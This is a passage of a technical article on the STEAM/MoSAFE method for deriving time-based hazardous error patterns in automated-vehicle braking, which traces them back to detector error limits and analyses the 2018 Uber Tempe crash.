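Safety engineers have included duration in descriptions of hazards before. Rau, Becker and Brewer, in *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, quote an example from the 2019 ISO/PAS 21448 in which an emergency brake activates unintentionally on a highway "at x m/s2 for y s". The example does not specify x and y, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate such values from the vehicle's driving policy and the laws of motion.

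Their work consists of a set of concepts, STEAM (the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model), and a procedure for applying them to a particular vehicle, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors). STEAM keeps the chain from insufficiency to harm in ISO 21448, but describes its links as patterns in time. For the vehicle as a whole, a hazardous behaviour pattern specifies the size and timing of a deviation from the intended behaviour that may lead to harm in a given scenario. Stopping 4.5 m behind a lorry instead of 5 m is a deviation but not a hazardous one. Losing all braking for half a second is often harmless too, because the vehicle can brake harder afterwards.

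The first half of MoSAFE covers Clause 6 of ISO 21448, which does not consider causes, so this half treats an interruption in braking the same way whether a detector, a tracker or a planner caused it.

### Sorting the conditions of a scene

A driving scene has too many properties to model at once, so STEAM sorts them by whether they affect how the vehicle's deviation leads to harm and whether they affect the driving system's input.

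| | Affects the system's input | Does not affect the input |
|---|---|---|
| Affects harm | a stopped car in the lane | road friction, for a vehicle with a camera |
| Does not affect harm | the colour of the stopped car | can be ignored |

The vehicle-level analysis needs only the top row. It has to include the position of the stopped car and the grip of the road, but not the car's colour, which doesn't affect how severe a collision is. Colour matters when engineers ask why a detector missed the car. All triggering conditions are in the left column.

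This saves work, but it does not make the conditions independent. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same collaboration, notes that poor visibility from rain or snow is likely to be more common when road friction is low. Rain can both cause the missed detection and lengthen the braking distance, so multiplying the two average probabilities would understate the risk.

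### Finding candidate deviations

The analyst starts with an intended behaviour and applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to it. This comes from hazard and operability studies. For a function that controls speed, Czarnecki and Kuwajima list these results:

| Intended behaviour | Deviation | Possible collision |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for a stationary vehicle | no braking for a time (braking interruption) | with the stationary vehicle |
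| | less braking than needed | with the stationary vehicle |
| | more braking than needed | another vehicle hits from behind |
| Keep a safe distance from a moving vehicle | no braking for a time | with the vehicle in front, when it brakes |
| | unintended acceleration | with the vehicle in front |
| | more braking than needed | another vehicle hits from behind |

Any hazard workshop could produce a list like this. MoSAFE also determines how much of each deviation the vehicle can tolerate.

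### A motion model of the approach

In the worked example, an automated vehicle approaches a stopped car. The model contains only the vehicle's position and speed, the stopped car's position, and the driving policy.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial speed, also the maximum speed | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| Distance to the stopped car | 117.5 m |
| Normal braking | 1 m/s² |
| Maximum braking | 8 m/s² |
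| Acceleration during an interruption | 1 m/s² |
| Intended gap when stopped | 5 m |

At each moment the policy calculates the constant braking that would stop the vehicle 5 m behind the car. With speed v and distance d to the car, this is

required braking = v² / (2(d − 5))

If the required deceleration is below 1 m/s², the vehicle may hold its maximum speed or accelerate back to it. If it is between 1 and 8 m/s², the vehicle brakes at that rate. If it is above 8 m/s², or if the vehicle is still moving inside the 5 m gap, the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s².

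The analyst first runs the model without any deviation to check that the policy itself is safe. The required braking starts at 15² / (2 × 112.5) = 1 m/s² and stays constant. The vehicle stops after 15 seconds and 112.5 m, leaving the intended gap. If it had hit the car, the specification would have been at fault, and there would have been no point in studying deviations from it.

A real policy would change its braking more smoothly than the modelled one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that the simplification is adequate because a smooth policy must still brake at close to the required level on average. They later compared the model with a full driving system in simulation.

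The next step is to inject deviations. The model divides time into 0.1-second steps, and in each step a switch either passes on the policy's command or overrides it. During an override, the vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² until it reaches 15 m/s, then holds that speed. This represents a vehicle that no longer detects the obstacle and resumes normal driving.

One of the published runs contains two interruptions, of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. After the first, the vehicle has to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² to stop in time. After the second, even braking at 8 m/s² is not enough, and the vehicle hits the car at 6 m/s.

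### The shortest interruption that causes contact

Czarnecki and Kuwajima report that the shortest interruption that can end in contact lasts 1.97 seconds, but they do not show how they derived it. The reconstruction below uses their motion model and gives the same figure.

Suppose the vehicle has been braking normally and has slowed to speed v when an interruption of τ seconds begins. All distances are in metres:

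- The stopped car is v²/2 + 5 away.
- The vehicle covers vτ + τ²/2 during the interruption, and its speed rises to v + τ.
- At maximum braking it then needs another (v + τ)²/16 to stop.

It avoids contact if the braking distance fits into the remaining space:

(v + τ)²/16 ≤ v²/2 + 5 − vτ − τ²/2

Multiplying by 16 and collecting the terms gives

7v² − 18τv + 80 − 9τ² ≥ 0

For a fixed τ, the left side is a parabola in v. For a short interruption it lies entirely above zero, so the vehicle is safe whenever the interruption begins. The parabola sinks as τ grows, and it first touches zero when its discriminant is zero:

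(18τ)² = 4 × 7 × (80 − 9τ²), so τ² = 35/9 and τ ≈ 1.97 s

The lowest point of the parabola is at v = 9τ/7, or about 2.5 m/s. An interruption is therefore most dangerous late in the approach, when the vehicle is 8.2 m from the car. The vehicle then covers 6.9 m without braking and reaches 4.5 m/s, which leaves 1.3 m, exactly the distance it needs to stop. After an earlier interruption, the vehicle has more room to brake hard. A later one begins at such a low speed that the vehicle takes longer to use up the gap.

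The time limit does not depend on the initial speed. A vehicle that approaches at 30 m/s with the same normal braking passes through the same state 8.2 m from the car, so it has the same 1.97-second limit. The higher initial speed does affect how severe a collision can be.

With normal braking b, maximum braking B, acceleration a and gap g, the same steps lead to

τ² = 2g(B − b) / ((B + a)(b + a))

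The formula shows which parts of the design determine the limit:

| Change to the example | Shortest interruption that causes contact |
|---|---|
| none | 1.97 s |
| maximum braking 4 m/s², as on a slippery road | 1.73 s |
| gap 2.5 m | 1.39 s |
| normal braking 2 m/s² | 1.49 s |
| vehicle coasts at constant speed instead of accelerating | 2.96 s |

Halving the gap shortens the time by more than twice as much as halving the maximum braking does. The assumption about acceleration matters most in this table, and it is cautious because a real vehicle may take a moment to speed up again.

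The model leaves out reaction time, which instead shortens how long the error can last. If the vehicle keeps accelerating for 0.3 seconds after it detects the car again, before it starts braking hard, those 0.3 seconds count as part of the interruption. The error itself can then last only about 1.67 seconds.

The formula also reproduces a result from Salay and colleagues for a different vehicle, with normal braking of 2.01 m/s², maximum braking of 2.86 m/s², acceleration of 3.02 m/s² and a 4 m gap. Using a physical analysis combined with simulation, they found that an interruption of 0.48 seconds was enough to cause a crash, and the formula gives the same duration. However, their interruption starts 19.65 m from the stopped car, while the formula gives about 15 m, possibly because their simulation included details that the formula omits.

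That vehicle tolerates an interruption only a quarter as long, mainly because its maximum braking is barely stronger than its normal braking and it accelerates hard when it loses the obstacle. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later used the same scenario and the same five frames. Such a figure needs to be recalculated for any other vehicle, since a change in brakes or policy can quadruple it.

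### From impact speed to severity

Longer interruptions lead to collisions at higher speeds. Czarnecki and Kuwajima convert impact speed into the severity classes of ISO 26262 with the Delta-V method, which estimates injuries from the sudden change in a vehicle's speed during a crash. The thresholds come from crash statistics for belted front-seat occupants.

| Severity | Impact speed | Shortest total interruption |
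|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 m/s (19 km/h) | 1.97 s |
| S1 | above 5.3 to 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) | 2.29 s |
| S2 | above 7.8 to 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) | 2.76 s |
| S3 | above 10.3 to 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 3.57 s |

Only 0.8 seconds separate the first contact from a possible S2 collision, in which occupants of the striking car may be severely injured. The table is cautious in treating the whole impact speed as the change in speed, since a car that hits another of equal mass changes speed by about half as much. The full value is nearly right for a collision with a lorry or bus.

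The classes cover only people inside the automated vehicle. A pedestrian struck at 19 km/h has no seat belt or crumple zone, so the S0 row does not apply if the obstacle is a person. The motion model could stay the same, but the analyst would need different injury statistics, which would give shorter limits for each class.

The reconstruction can be extended to these rows. For impact speeds above about 5.2 m/s, the worst interruption lasts right up to the collision, so the brakes never come back on. If the impact speed is u, the interruption must begin at a speed v where the distance needed to accelerate from v to u equals the distance to the car:

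(u² − v²)/2 = v²/2 + 5, so v² = u²/2 − 5 and τ = u − v

This gives 2.29 seconds for u = 5.3 and 2.76 seconds for u = 7.8, as published. For u = 10.3 it gives 3.37 seconds, not 3.57. One example confirms the lower value. A vehicle travelling at 7 m/s is 29.5 m from the car when it loses its braking. After accelerating for 3.4 seconds, it has covered that distance and reached about 10.4 m/s. The published S3 limit therefore appears to be about 0.2 seconds too long. This error is unsafe because an interruption of 3.4 or 3.5 seconds could cause a collision that the table rules out.

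### From durations to a pattern

An approach of 15 seconds contains 150 steps, and braking can be on or off in each. That allows about 10⁴⁵ different sequences, far too many to simulate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore group the sequences by one number, the total count of interrupted steps. The pattern with limits k_min and k_max contains every sequence ρ, meaning every set of interrupted steps, for which

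k_min ≤ |ρ| ≤ k_max

where |ρ| is the number of steps in the set. They convert the durations into steps by dividing by 0.1 seconds and rounding down. For any contact at all, 1.97 seconds becomes 19 steps. The patterns for higher severities begin one step above the limit of the class below:

| Pattern | Interrupted steps out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed free of collisions | 0 to 18 |
| May cause a collision | 19 or more |
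| May cause a collision of S1 or worse | 23 or more |
| May cause a collision of S2 or worse | 28 or more |
| May cause a collision of S3 | 36 or more |

With the corrected limit of 3.37 seconds, the last pattern would begin at 34.

The top event of the fault tree can now read: "The vehicle does not brake in 19 or more of the 150 steps of an approach to a stopped car." An engineer can check any recorded or simulated approach against this definition.

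#### Why a total is enough

Counting the steps discards their order, which is safe only if the limit is based on the worst arrangement of a given number of steps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, which they state without proof, that one interruption can always replace several and cause a higher impact speed. Between two interruptions, the policy brakes again, harder than before, so the vehicle recovers part of the safety margin it lost. If the interrupted steps are consecutive, the vehicle has no such chance to recover.

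In the run with two interruptions, the interruptions last 4 seconds in total and lead to an impact at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. By the reconstruction above, a single interruption of 4 seconds could cause an impact at 12.7 m/s.

#### What the pattern includes unnecessarily

The pattern is an over-approximation because it contains every sequence of interruptions that leads to a collision in this scenario, but also many that do not. For example, if the vehicle fails to brake for the first 6.8 seconds, it covers 102 m at 15 m/s and has 15.5 m left. It needs 14.1 m to stop at maximum braking, so it stops just short of the car. The pattern still includes this case, because the 68 interrupted steps are far above the 36 for a possible S3 collision.

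A more precise pattern would specify when the interruptions occur as well as how many steps they take up. It would exclude more harmless sequences, but would be harder to derive and to test components against. The simple count errs on the side of safety, because the pattern is at least as probable as a collision caused by interrupted braking. Designers may therefore have to meet a stricter limit than the vehicle needs.

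The probability of the pattern is for one approach, so the analyst multiplies it by how often such approaches occur to get a rate for the whole vehicle. With invented numbers, if the vehicle approaches a stopped car twice an hour and the acceptable rate for collisions of S1 or worse is one in 10 million hours, then 23 or more interrupted steps may occur in at most one approach in 20 million. This is again cautious, because it treats every occurrence of the pattern as a collision.

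### Braking too weakly

During an interruption, the policy cannot control the brakes, but if the vehicle brakes too weakly, the policy can keep correcting the error. Czarnecki and Kuwajima represent insufficient braking by reducing the required braking by a fraction η, which may vary over time. In the worst case, η stays at its highest allowed value.

With a 14% reduction, the vehicle starts braking about 97 m before the intended stopping point instead of 112.5 m. The calculated braking gets harder as the vehicle approaches, which makes up for most of the error, and the vehicle overshoots by less than 2.5 cm. With a 50% reduction, the overshoot is less than 2 m, which still fits into the 5 m gap.

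The motion model also gives an estimate of where this correction fails. Another reconstruction, for a constant reduction and brakes that can still deliver 8 m/s² at the end, gives

overshoot = 112.5 × η × 8^(−1/η) metres

The result is 0.9 m for a 50% reduction and reaches the full 5 m at about 74%. In this scenario, the vehicle can lose half of its required braking for the whole approach without a collision, but losing all of it for two seconds can cause one, depending on when the loss occurs. A fault tree with one box for "inadequate braking" would combine two deviations with very different limits.

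The harmless result depends on the road behind being clear. At a 50% reduction, the vehicle ends its approach with maximum braking, which could surprise a following driver. The two-vehicle model does not include a following vehicle, so it cannot assess that risk.

### Other manoeuvres and the missing sideways cases

Czarnecki and Kuwajima applied the same approach to other scenarios:

| Deviation | Scenarios |
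|---|---|
| Braking interruption | a stationary object ahead; a slower vehicle merging in front; a vehicle in front that brakes hard |
| Unintended acceleration | waiting behind a stopped vehicle; following a moving vehicle |
| Failure to yield | a junction with a stop sign |

Some of these had to be defined by a pattern other than the total number of steps. One alternative counts only consecutive steps, and another counts consecutive steps from the start of the scenario. For example, if a deviation is dangerous only when the vehicle reacts late to a sudden event, counting nineteen steps spread over the whole manoeuvre would describe the danger poorly.

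The analyst needs to start each case with an intended behaviour. Published rule sets such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which defines safe distances and proper responses mathematically, can supply one for many traffic situations. Simple equations may not be enough for complicated behaviour by other road users, or for a vehicle that swerves at the limit of its tyres. Czarnecki and Kuwajima expect that engineers will have to sample such cases in simulation, which takes more computing and may miss the worst one.

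They list unnecessary hard braking as a deviation but did not model it. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures unnecessary braking by calculating the deceleration that a false detection would call for. In one example, the system tracked a nonexistent object for 19 seconds, about 25 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 8 m/s. The required braking stayed between 0.2 and 1.6 m/s². This would not look like an emergency at any single moment, so a limit on braking strength alone would miss the error, but a pattern that included its duration could catch it.

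The larger gap is steering, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima leave to future research. Rau and colleagues describe a steering hazard in which an automated vehicle is using the shoulder lane of a motorway. Snow hides the lane markings and sticks to the radar, so the system also loses the guard rail as a reference. The vehicle drifts into the next lane and may sideswipe another vehicle.

A sideways pattern would have to combine the drift's direction, speed and duration. A vehicle half a metre from the lane marking, drifting towards it at 0.25 m/s, crosses it in two seconds. Whether this causes harm depends on the traffic in the next lane, which keeps moving during the manoeuvre. The braking example is simpler because the stopped car stays where it is.

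## Tracing dangerous behaviour back through the components

Once the top event is defined as "no braking in 19 or more of 150 steps", the analyst has to find the errors inside the driving system that could cause it. In MoSAFE, the analyst derives these errors from models of the components instead of listing them from experience, as in a conventional tree. The analyst starts at the braking command and works back towards the sensors, finding the sequences of input errors that would make each component's output dangerous.

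### Weakest preconditions

The reasoning comes from program verification. In 1975 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the weakest precondition as a tool for proving programs correct. The programmer states a postcondition, a condition that should hold after a piece of code has run. The weakest precondition describes every starting state from which the code finishes with the postcondition true. For the instruction x := x + 1 and the postcondition x > 10, the weakest precondition is x > 9. The condition x > 50 also guarantees the result, but it leaves out values that work, such as 20.

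For an assignment, the programmer takes the postcondition and replaces the variable with the expression assigned to it. For a branch with test B, instructions S₁ and S₂, and postcondition Q, the rule is

wp(if B then S₁ else S₂, Q) = (B and wp(S₁, Q)) or (not B and wp(S₂, Q))

A programmer normally chooses a desirable postcondition. A safety engineer can choose a hazard instead, and then the weakest precondition describes what leads to it. Consider a program that brakes for anything measured as closer than 40 m:

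```
if distance < 40 then brake := on else brake := off
```

Suppose an obstacle is 20 m away and the hazard is that the brake is off. The first branch always switches the brake on, so it cannot cause the hazard. The second branch always switches it off, so the weakest precondition is a measured distance of 40 m or more. The hazard therefore occurs if the distance measurement is at least 20 m too long. The branch rule has the form of a small fault tree, with an OR gate above two AND gates.

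Engineers were applying this kind of reasoning to software by the early 1980s. *Fault Tree and Cause Consequence Analysis for Control Software Validation* (1982), a Danish report, applied fault trees to one type of instruction at a time, from assignments and loops to interrupts. Leveson and Harvey (1983), in *Analyzing Software Safety*, described software fault tree analysis as a way to analyse the safety of a design. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, a hazard can never occur if its weakest precondition is false, but if the precondition is true, the program is inherently unsafe and needs to be changed. In the braking example, the precondition is neither always true nor always false, because it depends on the measured distance, so it identifies the input error engineers have to prevent.

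Clarke and McDermid (1993), in *Software fault trees and weakest preconditions*, criticised the fault tree templates that Leveson and others had written for statements in the Ada programming language. The templates covered logic errors in the program but not compiler or memory errors. They also started from the failure of a statement instead of working back from a system hazard, which confused engineers used to ordinary fault trees. The paper showed how to express the trees as weakest preconditions.

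Czarnecki and Kuwajima cite this work as a predecessor of their own. Each node in the earlier trees is a single fault, such as a defective line of code or a corrupted memory cell. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply the same backward reasoning to sequences of errors, because one missed frame is usually harmless.

### Switches between the components

To find these sequences, Czarnecki and Kuwajima add a sensor, an object detector, a tracker and a speed measurement to the simple motion model of the approach. The detailed model also includes fog, the scenery and the appearance of the stopped car, because these affect what the sensor records.

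The detector outputs a distance between zero and its maximum range, where the maximum range means "no object". A missed detection occurs when it outputs the maximum range even though the car is closer than that. Without errors, the detailed model behaves exactly like the simple one if the maximum range exceeds the initial distance of 117.5 m.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima place switches between the components. One kind of switch replaces a signal with its correct value, and another replaces it with "no object" in chosen steps. The analyst can then run the model in four ways:

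| Injected error | What happens in the rest of the model |
|---|---|
| none | every component runs normally |
| no braking in chosen steps | the planner receives the correct distance and speed |
| tracker misses in chosen steps | the planner runs normally, with the correct speed |
| detector misses in chosen steps | the tracker and planner run normally, with the correct speed |

The correct values keep other errors out of the comparison. If the vehicle stops braking in the third run, only the tracker misses can be responsible.

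The comparison between runs defines the weakest precondition pattern. Let P be the dangerous braking pattern and ρ a set of steps in which the tracker reports no object. Then

wpp(P) = { ρ : commands with ρ injected at the tracker's output ⊆ commands with P injected at the planner's output }

The tracker-miss pattern contains every sequence of tracker misses that makes the planner behave as though the analyst had injected a dangerous braking interruption directly, and no other sequences.

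### The planner: one miss, one interruption

When the tracker reports no object, the planner receives the maximum range as its distance input. For an illustrative maximum range of 150 m and a speed of 15 m/s, the required braking is 15² / (2 × 145), or 0.78 m/s². This is below the 1 m/s² at which the policy starts to brake, so the vehicle holds its speed. At any lower speed it accelerates. An injected braking interruption has the same effect.

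If the tracker misses the object in step 40, the planner stops braking in that step and brakes again as soon as the tracker detects the object again. Each miss causes one step without braking, so 19 or more misses in 150 steps cause 19 or more steps without braking.

This result depends on the planner having no memory or delay. If the vehicle needs three extra steps after each gap to change from accelerating to braking, five isolated misses could interrupt braking for 20 steps, which is enough to enter the dangerous pattern. Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend including such delays when applying the method to a real vehicle.

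### The tracker: the same count, different results

The tracker is harder to analyse because its output depends on earlier frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima reduce it to the rule that keeps an object alive. The tracker reports no object only if the detector has found none in the current step or in any of the c steps before it. Otherwise, the model passes on the correct distance. (Their description in words ends the track one step earlier than their formula does. The calculations here follow the formula.)

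Their own test software has a tracker that bridges nine missed frames. Using c = 9 in the 150-step example gives these results:

| Sequence of detector misses | Detector misses | Tracker misses |
|---|---|---|
| unbroken run in mid-approach | 9 | 0 |
| unbroken run in mid-approach | 10 | 1 |
| unbroken run in mid-approach | 28 | 19 |
| unbroken run from the first frame | 19 | 19 |
| every second frame, starting with a detection | 75 | 0 |
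| nine misses after every detection | 135 | 0 |

The tracker cannot help with a run of missed frames that starts at the first frame, because it has no earlier detection to carry forward. In the last row, the detector misses 90% of all frames, yet the vehicle brakes normally. A real tracker would do worse, because it would have to estimate the distance during each gap, whereas the model supplies the correct value.

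Czarnecki and Kuwajima call the exact pattern difficult to specify. For a tracker this simple, it can be reconstructed from the lengths of the runs. Let L₀ be the number of misses before the first detection, and L₁, L₂ and so on the lengths of the later runs. The sequence is dangerous if

L₀ + max(0, L₁ − 9) + max(0, L₂ − 9) + … ≥ 19

The analysis instead uses a simpler pattern that contains every sequence with at least 19 detector misses in 150 frames, in any order. This pattern includes all the dangerous sequences because the modelled tracker can remove misses but never add any, so 19 tracker misses require at least 19 detector misses. The minimum cannot be higher, because 19 misses from the first frame are enough to make a sequence dangerous.

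The simple pattern has no upper limit below 150. An unbroken run of 28 detector misses could produce a braking pattern of only 19 to 22 interrupted steps, and so could a longer sequence with more of its misses bridged.

#### What the simple count gains and loses

With the simple pattern, a tester can check a detector recording just by counting misses. The detector's supplier doesn't need to know how the tracker works, and the count remains valid if the manufacturer installs a different tracker that also never adds misses.

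A drawback of this limit is that it ignores the tracker, which can bridge up to nine misses in a row once it has an object. The limit would be the same for a vehicle with no tracker. If the detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 10%, for example, it would have 19 or more misses in about one approach in six. A run of ten misses, the shortest that the tracker could not bridge, would occur in only about one approach in 80 million. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes long runs more likely, but a limit based on the simple count could still reject a detector that is safe with its tracker.

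The assumption that a tracker never adds misses also needs checking. Many trackers wait for several detections before they report a new object, so that a single false detection does not make the vehicle brake. If a tracker needs three detections in a row, and the detector repeatedly misses the car in one frame and then finds it in the next two, the tracker would never report the car. After 19 frames the detector would have missed the car seven times and the tracker 19 times, so a limit of 19 detector misses would be unsafe for this tracker.

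### Reading the arrows

Czarnecki and Kuwajima draw the result as a fault tree whose nodes are patterns. In outline, it looks like this:

```
Detector misses:     →    Tracker misses:      →    No braking:
exact pattern             19+ of 150 steps          19+ of 150 steps
      ⇓
Detector misses:
19+ of 150 frames, in any order
```

Each node is true or false for a whole approach. The node includes the timing, so the tree needs no special gate for it.

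A single arrow stands for cause and effect. The pattern on its right occurs, usually after a short delay, if and only if the pattern on its left occurs. The double arrow stands for logical implication without causation. Any sequence that belongs to the exact pattern also belongs to the larger pattern that contains it. The two nodes describe the same frames, so there is no delay between them.

The three nodes in the top row form a structural causal model. This is a diagram without loops in which each node is a variable, and a function calculates its value from the nodes that point to it. The variables record whether a pattern occurs, and each function copies the value of the node to its left. The same three nodes also form a fault tree, with the braking pattern as its top event. The double arrow and the node below it extend both notations.

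The lower node is at least as probable as the braking pattern, so limiting the node's probability also limits the pattern's. But making the lower node true does not make the vehicle stop braking. If a tester injects a miss in every second frame, the vehicle will brake normally, and anyone who reads the double arrow as a cause will wrongly conclude that the model has failed.

Longer chains may need several double arrows, because an analyst may have to derive the precondition of a pattern that is already too large and then enlarge the result again. Each enlargement can add harmless sequences and so make the requirement on the detector stricter. If the detector can't meet that requirement, the double arrows show where a more precise derivation might help.

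The example is a single chain because only one input to each component is wrong at a time. Errors on two inputs to the same component would make the tree branch. Czarnecki and Kuwajima worked out the patterns by hand and expect larger systems to need software support.

The published detector thresholds are also slightly inconsistent with the braking thresholds, which they should equal by the paper's argument. The braking pattern for a possible S3 collision starts at 36 steps, but the matching detector pattern starts at 35. The detector patterns for S1 and S2 are also one step lower, at 22 and 27 instead of 23 and 28. Starting one step early is harmless in itself, but both published S3 values are above the corrected 34.

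### Why the derivation stops at a neural network

The planner and the tracker in the example are conventional software, so engineers can check the code against the model. For the detector, the next step back would be to describe every sequence of 150 camera images in which the network misses the car at least 19 times. Nobody knows how to describe this set in a usable form, because the network's behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values that an inspector cannot read as rules.

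Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat the sensor and the detector together as a source of random errors and estimate the error rates by testing. The detector's error pattern becomes a basic event in the fault tree.

Fog does not appear in the tree as a cause, although ISO 21448 asks engineers to identify triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that identifying them may be neither feasible nor necessary. A network can miss an object because of something next to it, or because of image noise that nobody can describe. To prove that fog caused a miss, an engineer might need an otherwise identical image without the fog, which may be impossible to create. They consider measured error rates under different conditions sufficient for a safety argument, but concede that knowing the cause can strengthen the argument and help engineers correct the weakness.

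The position of the neural networks determines how much of the system the analyst can cover. The braking example has no prediction module because the stopped car stays where it is. In traffic, a neural prediction module between the tracker and the planner would stop the derivation before it reached the tracker. Engineers could still set a limit on wrong predictions, but they would have to test the prediction module together with everything that feeds it.

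### When one network does the driving

In an end-to-end design, a network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands, so the derivation stops almost immediately. Even if the network has separate modules, they usually exchange latent representations, which are lists of numbers whose meaning developed during training. An engineer cannot inject "no object" into such a signal without knowing which numbers represent the object, and cannot set a limit on how often the object is missing from it.

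Developers can train a decoder to turn some of these numbers back into a readable list of objects. Czarnecki and Kuwajima regard this as incomplete. The list may leave out information that the rest of the network uses, or it may include a stopped car that has no effect on the rest of the network. A correct list is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle will brake.

Training the whole system together doesn't in itself prevent engineers from tracing dangerous behaviour to components. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider their method applicable to jointly trained systems that combine networks with adapted versions of classical algorithms. The vehicle-level half of MoSAFE works for any design, because the 1.97-second limit follows from the brakes and the driving policy. Engineers can test whether an end-to-end vehicle fails to brake in 19 or more steps, but they can't divide that limit among its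 parts.

By 2026, end-to-end driving had become a major commercial field. Nikkei Business's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026) describes a summit on it that two Japanese trade publications held in September, with speakers from companies including Toyota, NVIDIA, Wayve and Momenta. This sponsored report shows the industry's interest, but not what share of automated vehicles use such a design.

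At the summit, NVIDIA presented a design that combines both approaches. A "classical stack" and a "reasoning stack", which is based on a large neural model, each propose a path. An arbitration layer evaluates the two and chooses one in real time. If that layer is conventional code, an analyst could continue the fault tree through it:

```
Vehicle does not brake
└─ OR
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ Arbitration layer chooses the classical path
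   │  └─ Classical path does not include braking
   └─ AND
      ├─ Arbitration layer chooses the reasoning path
      └─ Reasoning path does not include braking
```

This has the same form as the weakest precondition of an if-statement. The derivation could continue into the conventional parts of the classical stack, while the reasoning path would remain a basic event. Whether the vehicle is safer than it would be with one stack depends on how often the arbitration layer chooses the wrong path. If that layer is also a neural network, engineers have to measure that rate by testing.

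The other option is to test the complete system as a black box. Such tests can search for any dangerous input or the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. They run the actual software without needing a model of it, but they may take very many runs and cannot rule out remaining dangerous cases. Czarnecki and Kuwajima hope for methods for reasoning about end-to-end systems module by module, and expect these to be probabilistic. For now, an end-to-end design leaves analysts without most of the fault tree below the top event.

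### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle's human operator was looking at a phone, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and risk assessment.

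NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the driving system recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stays in place |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays in place |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between the left lane and staying in place |
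| 2.6 | bicycle | stays in place |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stays in place, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the test vehicle's lane |

The system first detected the pedestrian when the vehicle was about 107 m away and tracked her until the impact, so missed detections do not explain the crash. A count of them would have stayed close to zero.

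Until the last 1.5 seconds, none of the predicted paths for the woman crossing the road intersected the vehicle's own, so nothing prompted the planner to avoid her. The system predicted an object's path from its classification and tracking history. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the woman's classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known movement.

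The lost history explains why the system sometimes predicted that she would stay in place, but not why it predicted at other times that she would be in the left lane. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the system kept classifying her as a bicycle and could use her recent positions. At an ordinary walking pace, she moved more than a metre sideways in that second. The system still predicted that she would follow the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to bicycles.

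The dangerous error was therefore a predicted path that stayed wrong for about four seconds, and the repeated loss of tracking history was only one cause. The NTSB names two others: the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. A hazardous error pattern for this case would be defined by the number of time steps in which a crossing pedestrian's predicted path wrongly stays clear of the vehicle's lane.

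The planner then suppressed emergency braking for another second. Uber had designed the system to do this whenever avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or changing the braking very abruptly, to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. If the system still could not avoid the collision after that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually.

The recorded speeds allow an estimate of the effect of that one-second delay. When the system recognised the danger, the vehicle was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 19.3² / (2 × 22), or about 8.5 m/s². This exceeded Uber's limit, but police tests found that the vehicle could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the vehicle just in time or, because brakes take a moment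 to reach full force, at least greatly reduced the impact speed. Under ISO 21448, the suppression rule was an insufficiency of specification.

MoSAFE's backward reasoning can handle this crash, but the published braking model would have missed it because it has no prediction module and its tracker can only remove errors. In Uber's system, changing an object's label was enough to erase the record of its movement. This rule was a design decision, so an engineer could have traced its effects without understanding the neural networks. The analysis would have needed to include misclassification as an error and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk as a scenario. That scenario was foreseeable, since Uber's operators had occasionally met such pedestrians and their training covered them.

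A complete tree would also need an AND gate for the safeguards outside Uber's software. The operator did not take over in time, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving because of possible radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

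After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version, the system classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Because that version differed in several ways, the simulation does not show whether keeping the tracking history alone would have prevented the crash.

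## From error patterns to limits on a neural network's error rate

Tracing a dangerous braking interruption back to the object detector produces a threshold, such as 19 missed frames out of 150. Before a supplier can use this threshold to build a detector, engineers must check that it holds for the real driving software and then decide how often the detector may reach it.

### Checking the threshold in simulation

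Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared their braking model with simulated drives by WISE-ADS, a complete driving system that they had also run on a 2015 Lincoln MKZ. A neural network detects objects in the system's lidar data, and the tracker, planners and controllers are conventional software. The simulator used a detailed model of the car's motion, and test-track drives had confirmed that the simulated braking closely resembles the real car's.

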